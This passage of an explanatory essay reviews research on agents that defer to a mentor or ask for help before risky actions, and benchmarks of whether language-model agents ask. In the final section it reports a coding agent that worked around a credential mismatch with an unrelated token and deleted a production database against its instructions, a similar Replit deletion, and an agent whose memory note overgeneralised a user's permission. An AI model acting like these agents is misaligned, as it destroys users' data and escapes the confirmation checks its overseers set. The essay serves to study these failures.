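Cohen and Hutter scale all values to lie between 0 and 1, and suggest that Z could be uniform between 0 and 2. If X is 0.9 and Y is 0.4, the agent defers with probability 25%. If Y is 0.8, the probability falls to 5%. The agent is therefore most likely to ask when the mentor might do much better than the agent's own cautious plan.

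The level β controls how pessimistic the agent is. For the ship with a 79% chance of typical ice, 20% of mild ice and 1% of severe ice, β = 0.95 leaves severe ice out of the set, so the ship takes the direct route. With β = 0.995, severe ice is in the set, so the ship takes the detour. Like a percentile, the rule drops unlikely models no matter how bad their outcomes are.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a high enough β makes the agent respect precedent. For any given event that has never happened, such as the agent taking some new kind of action, there is a high probability that the agent will never be the first to cause it. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

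The proof uses an imaginary environment that is identical to the true one until the event happens, after which all rewards are 0. Before the event, both environments predict the same observations, so no evidence can favor the true one over the imaginary one. If β is high enough, the imaginary environment stays in the agent's uncertainty set. Any action that would cause the event then has a worst-case value of 0. The agent therefore chooses another action, or defers to the mentor if every action has a worst-case value of 0.

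If w is the probability that the agent initially gives to the imaginary environment, the chance that it ever breaks the precedent is at most

(1 − β)/w

For example, if w is 1 in a million, the agent needs β = 0.99999999 to keep this chance below 1%. Strange or complicated events tend to have a small w, so protection against them requires extreme pessimism. The theorem applies equally to good events. An agent pessimistic enough to avoid every complicated disaster will also avoid many harmless or useful novelties, at least until the mentor tries them.

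The theorem also gives little protection against rare catastrophes from familiar actions. Cohen and Hutter define an event by the agent's history and its next action, so the theorem mainly covers new actions. If the mentor has safely taken an action 500 times, the action has a precedent, even if it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each time.

Despite the agent's caution, its policy is in the long run worth at least as much as the mentor's, and the probability that it defers falls to 0. It can even do better than the mentor. In Cohen and Hutter's example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 1/2. The agent ends up taking the better action more than half the time, whatever β is.

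The only requirement on the mentor in these results is that its policy is one of those the agent considers possible. The mentor doesn't have to be safe, but an unsafe one may cause the catastrophe itself. The agent doesn't need a notion of similar situations, but its set of possible environments must include the true one from the start. That is a strong requirement unless the set is enormous, and no computer can carry out the calculation for an enormous set. Cohen and Hutter ran no experiments, and they give no limit on how long the agent takes to match the mentor or how many times it asks for help before then.

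### Why an agent that rarely asks can be nearly sure to fail

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) quantifies this without Bayesian calculations. In each of T rounds, the agent sees an input, such as a patient's scan, and either acts or asks a mentor. If asked, the mentor shows what it would do. The payoff for a round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The agent never observes this payoff, because in practice one sees only whether a catastrophe occurred.

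The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of getting through all T rounds safely. Most learning theory uses the sum or average instead, which can give a very different result. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 rounds, and each mistake has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Its average payoff is 0.9999, but its chance of surviving all the rounds is only 37%.

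Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Plaut and colleagues want both regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to approach 0 as the number of rounds T grows.

Some link between situations is necessary, because otherwise an answer about one input would say nothing about any other. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation. If the agent takes the action that the mentor would take for a similar input, its payoff is lower than with the right action by at most L times the distance between the two inputs. (L is a fixed constant here, not the loss from a catastrophe.)

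Even with this assumption, an agent that rarely asks can be almost certain to fail. Plaut and colleagues prove this by dividing the possible inputs, which are numbers from 0 to 1, into many small sections. In each section, one of the two actions is perfectly safe, and which one varies between sections without any pattern. The other action is slightly dangerous in the middle of the section and harmless at its edges, so local generalisation still holds.

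Suppose the agent asks for help 1,000 times over a million rounds, with 10,000 sections and L = 1. In at least 9,000 sections it never asks, so it can only guess and is wrong in about half of them. Each wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, but the agent takes so many that its chance of reaching the end without one is only about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would be certain to do so.

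One can choose the number of sections so that it grows faster than the number of questions but more slowly than T. The agent's chance of survival then approaches 0 as T grows. An agent in such an environment therefore has to ask in a substantial share of rounds for as long as it operates.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy is simple. Plaut and colleagues assume that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class isn't too rich for an ordinary learner. They measure richness by the Littlestone or VC dimension, which are both standard ways to describe how many patterns a class can fit. With the VC dimension, the inputs must also be spread out, so that an adversary can't concentrate them on a few difficult points.

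The first part of their algorithm learns which policies in the class agree with the mentor by asking the mentor questions at random times. The second part checks in each round whether the mentor has already shown it the action it is about to take for a similar input, and asks for help if there is no such input within a set distance. The first part keeps mistakes infrequent, and the second makes each mistake only slightly dangerous. With both parts, regret and the rate of asking approach 0.

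The mentor doesn't have to be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as the mentor. If the mentor has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about the same chance. Like Cohen and Hutter's results, these are theorems, with no experiments to support them.

### When a mistake changes the future

An agent that has the option of doing nothing can easily avoid catastrophe, so we also want to know whether an agent can earn a high reward. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to MDPs with infinitely many states, some of which the agent can never leave.

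Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called Heaven or Hell. One action leads to a high reward forever and the other to a low reward forever. An agent that cannot ask for help learns which is which only after it has made a choice it can't undo. Some theories would count an agent in Hell as successful because it does as well as anyone could from there. They instead measure the agent's regret by comparing its total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the agent goes to Hell and the mentor would have gone to Heaven, the regret grows with every step.

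They build their result in three stages:

1. They start with an ordinary learner that sees the right action after every round, and show that it still works if it sees the right action only in a random sample of rounds.
2. They add the rule of asking in unfamiliar situations, which turns the learner into one that avoids catastrophe.
3. They prove that any algorithm with this general ability to avoid catastrophe also earns nearly as much as the mentor.

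The surprising third stage works because the "payoff" in the second stage can stand for the probability of moving to any particular set of states. An agent that does nearly as well as the mentor for every such payoff must visit nearly the same states as the mentor, and therefore earns nearly the same reward. This does not imply that avoiding catastrophe in one particular MDP is enough to earn a high reward there.

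The average regret per step and the rate of asking both approach 0, but slowly. If n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, the number of questions grows as T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) in the 2024 paper and as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) in the 2025 paper. The table shows the results after a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, 2024 | Share of steps with a question, 2025 |
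|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

A real robot or medical system would need many more than ten dimensions, so the bounds allow it to ask nearly all the time. They allow so many questions because the agent starts with no data and has to cover the whole space of situations by asking. In the later paper, Plaut and colleagues suggest that an initial set of records could greatly reduce the number of questions.

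They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, because part of it is very slow to compute and it needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are. They give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry a similar risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure based on size alone would treat a dangerous case as familiar, and the agent wouldn't ask for help. The theory also assumes that the agent can see the state, so it doesn't directly cover the two-door problem, where the danger is hidden.

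### Shields that learn from catastrophes

Some agents have no mentor and can learn about a danger only from accidents. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, propose that such an agent should at least never repeat an accident. They use a shield, which is a filter that stops an agent from taking certain actions in certain states. Designers usually specify the shield in advance, but this agent starts with an empty list and adds each state-action pair that turns out to be catastrophic. The shield then blocks every pair on the list, and other agents can use the same list.

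Shperberg and colleagues tested this in a small grid where the reward is 10 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for stepping into lava. About 94% of episodes have no lava. In the others, lava can appear in so many arrangements that some will probably never occur twice. They added the shield to PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, and compared it with PPO alone and with several methods designed for safety.

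The agent with the shield was the only one that quickly learned the best policy, and it never repeated a mistake. All the others repeated at least one mistake within 200 episodes. The most cautious method had fewer accidents, but only because it almost never moved. When ten agents shared a shield, they learned the best policy about ten times faster than when each had its own.

The simulation provides evidence beyond a theorem, but the researchers designed the toy grid for the method and averaged only five runs. They assume that the states are discrete, that the list fits in memory, and that someone immediately tells the agent which action caused the catastrophe. The last assumption is particularly generous, since a car may crash because of a decision made several seconds earlier, after which nothing could have prevented the crash.

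The exact list does not generalise between situations, so it cannot block a mistake that differs even slightly from an earlier one. A trained classifier could generalise, but it might also block safe actions or allow an old mistake again. Shperberg and colleagues suggest combining the two but leave this to future work.

A shield that learns which actions to block from past catastrophes cannot prevent the first one. Sharing a shield across a fleet of cars helps if one car's crash can protect the others, but not if the first accident destroys the whole fleet. The shield can also block actions that are worth taking. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 10,000, an action with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe is worth taking, but the shield bans it permanently after a single accident.

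### Do language-model agents ask?

All these methods require the agent to recognise when it should ask. Agents built on large language models offer a practical test of this ability, because they now delete files, send emails and change software for users they could ask first.

In April 2026 Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when a credential didn't match. It looked for a way around the problem without asking for help, and found an access token in an unrelated file. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that a single command then erased the database and its backups, causing a 30-hour outage.

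The agent already had instructions to ask. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that these instructions prohibited destructive or irreversible commands unless the user explicitly requested them. According to PocketOS's founder, whose account is the source for most of the story, the hosting company, Railway, also allowed the deletion without any confirmation. Railway later told Live Science, for *'I violated every principle I was given'*, that it had restored the data, but the agent could not have relied on that when it acted.

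Fortune (2025) reported a similar case from the year before, in which an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions not to proceed without human approval.

Such cases show that the failure happens but not how often. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether ten recent models ask at the right times, using 156 short scenarios. Many of the scenarios come in pairs that differ in one feature, such as whether the agent moves a file to the trash, where the user can recover it, or deletes it permanently. In each scenario, the model can act, ask for permission, ask for missing information or refuse.

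Making an action irreversible made the models more careful, reducing the share of trials in which they chose to act by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are rough because about half of the pairs that varied the stakes or reversibility also changed something else.

However, the models were judging actions that someone described to them. When Pochampally gave them 48 of the scenarios as tasks to carry out with simulated tools, every model stopped to ask less often than its judgments suggested, and one model's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The comparison isn't perfect, since a model with tools could choose a milder action than the one described. Even so, a developer who only asks a model what it would do is likely to overestimate how often it will check with the user.

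*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tested agents on their actions. It used 263 pairs of tasks, with one version safe to carry out and the other containing a reason to stop, such as conflicting records. An agent gets credit only if it completes the safe version and stops to refuse or ask in the other, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0. The best of 17 models scored 59.5%, and 13 scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at stopping when they should.

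One common failure was stopping too late. When a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook on the next one, some agents cancelled first and then found no suitable seat. They reported the problem correctly, but the passenger had no flight. The order of actions matters as much here as the decision to ask. Looking for a seat before cancelling is like listening at the doors before opening one.

Users also have reasons to discourage questions. Fortune (2026) notes that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets users specify which actions require permission, but some programmers prefer to let it decide more on its own to save time. A user annoyed by questions about trivial actions may turn off the important ones as well.

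An agent with a memory can make the same mistake without anyone changing a setting. In an example from *The Memory Trap* (2026), a user asks an agent to delete a file from a personal test machine. When the agent asks for confirmation, the user tells it to just do it. The agent saves a note that this user prefers action to confirmation, "even for irreversible actions", although the user never said that. In a later task, the user asks it to remove an unreliable step that restores the access policy on some stored data. Without the note, the agent behaved safely in all ten runs, for instance by warning that the data might be less protected and asking whether to go ahead.

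Clear rules seem to help. When Pochampally gave three of the models an explicit policy for when to act and when to ask, they followed it with at least 97% accuracy. But a written rule can still fail, as it did with the PocketOS agent, and when the loss is 10,000 times the gain, even a 3% failure rate would be far too high. A confirmation step in the database would not have depended on the agent's judgment.
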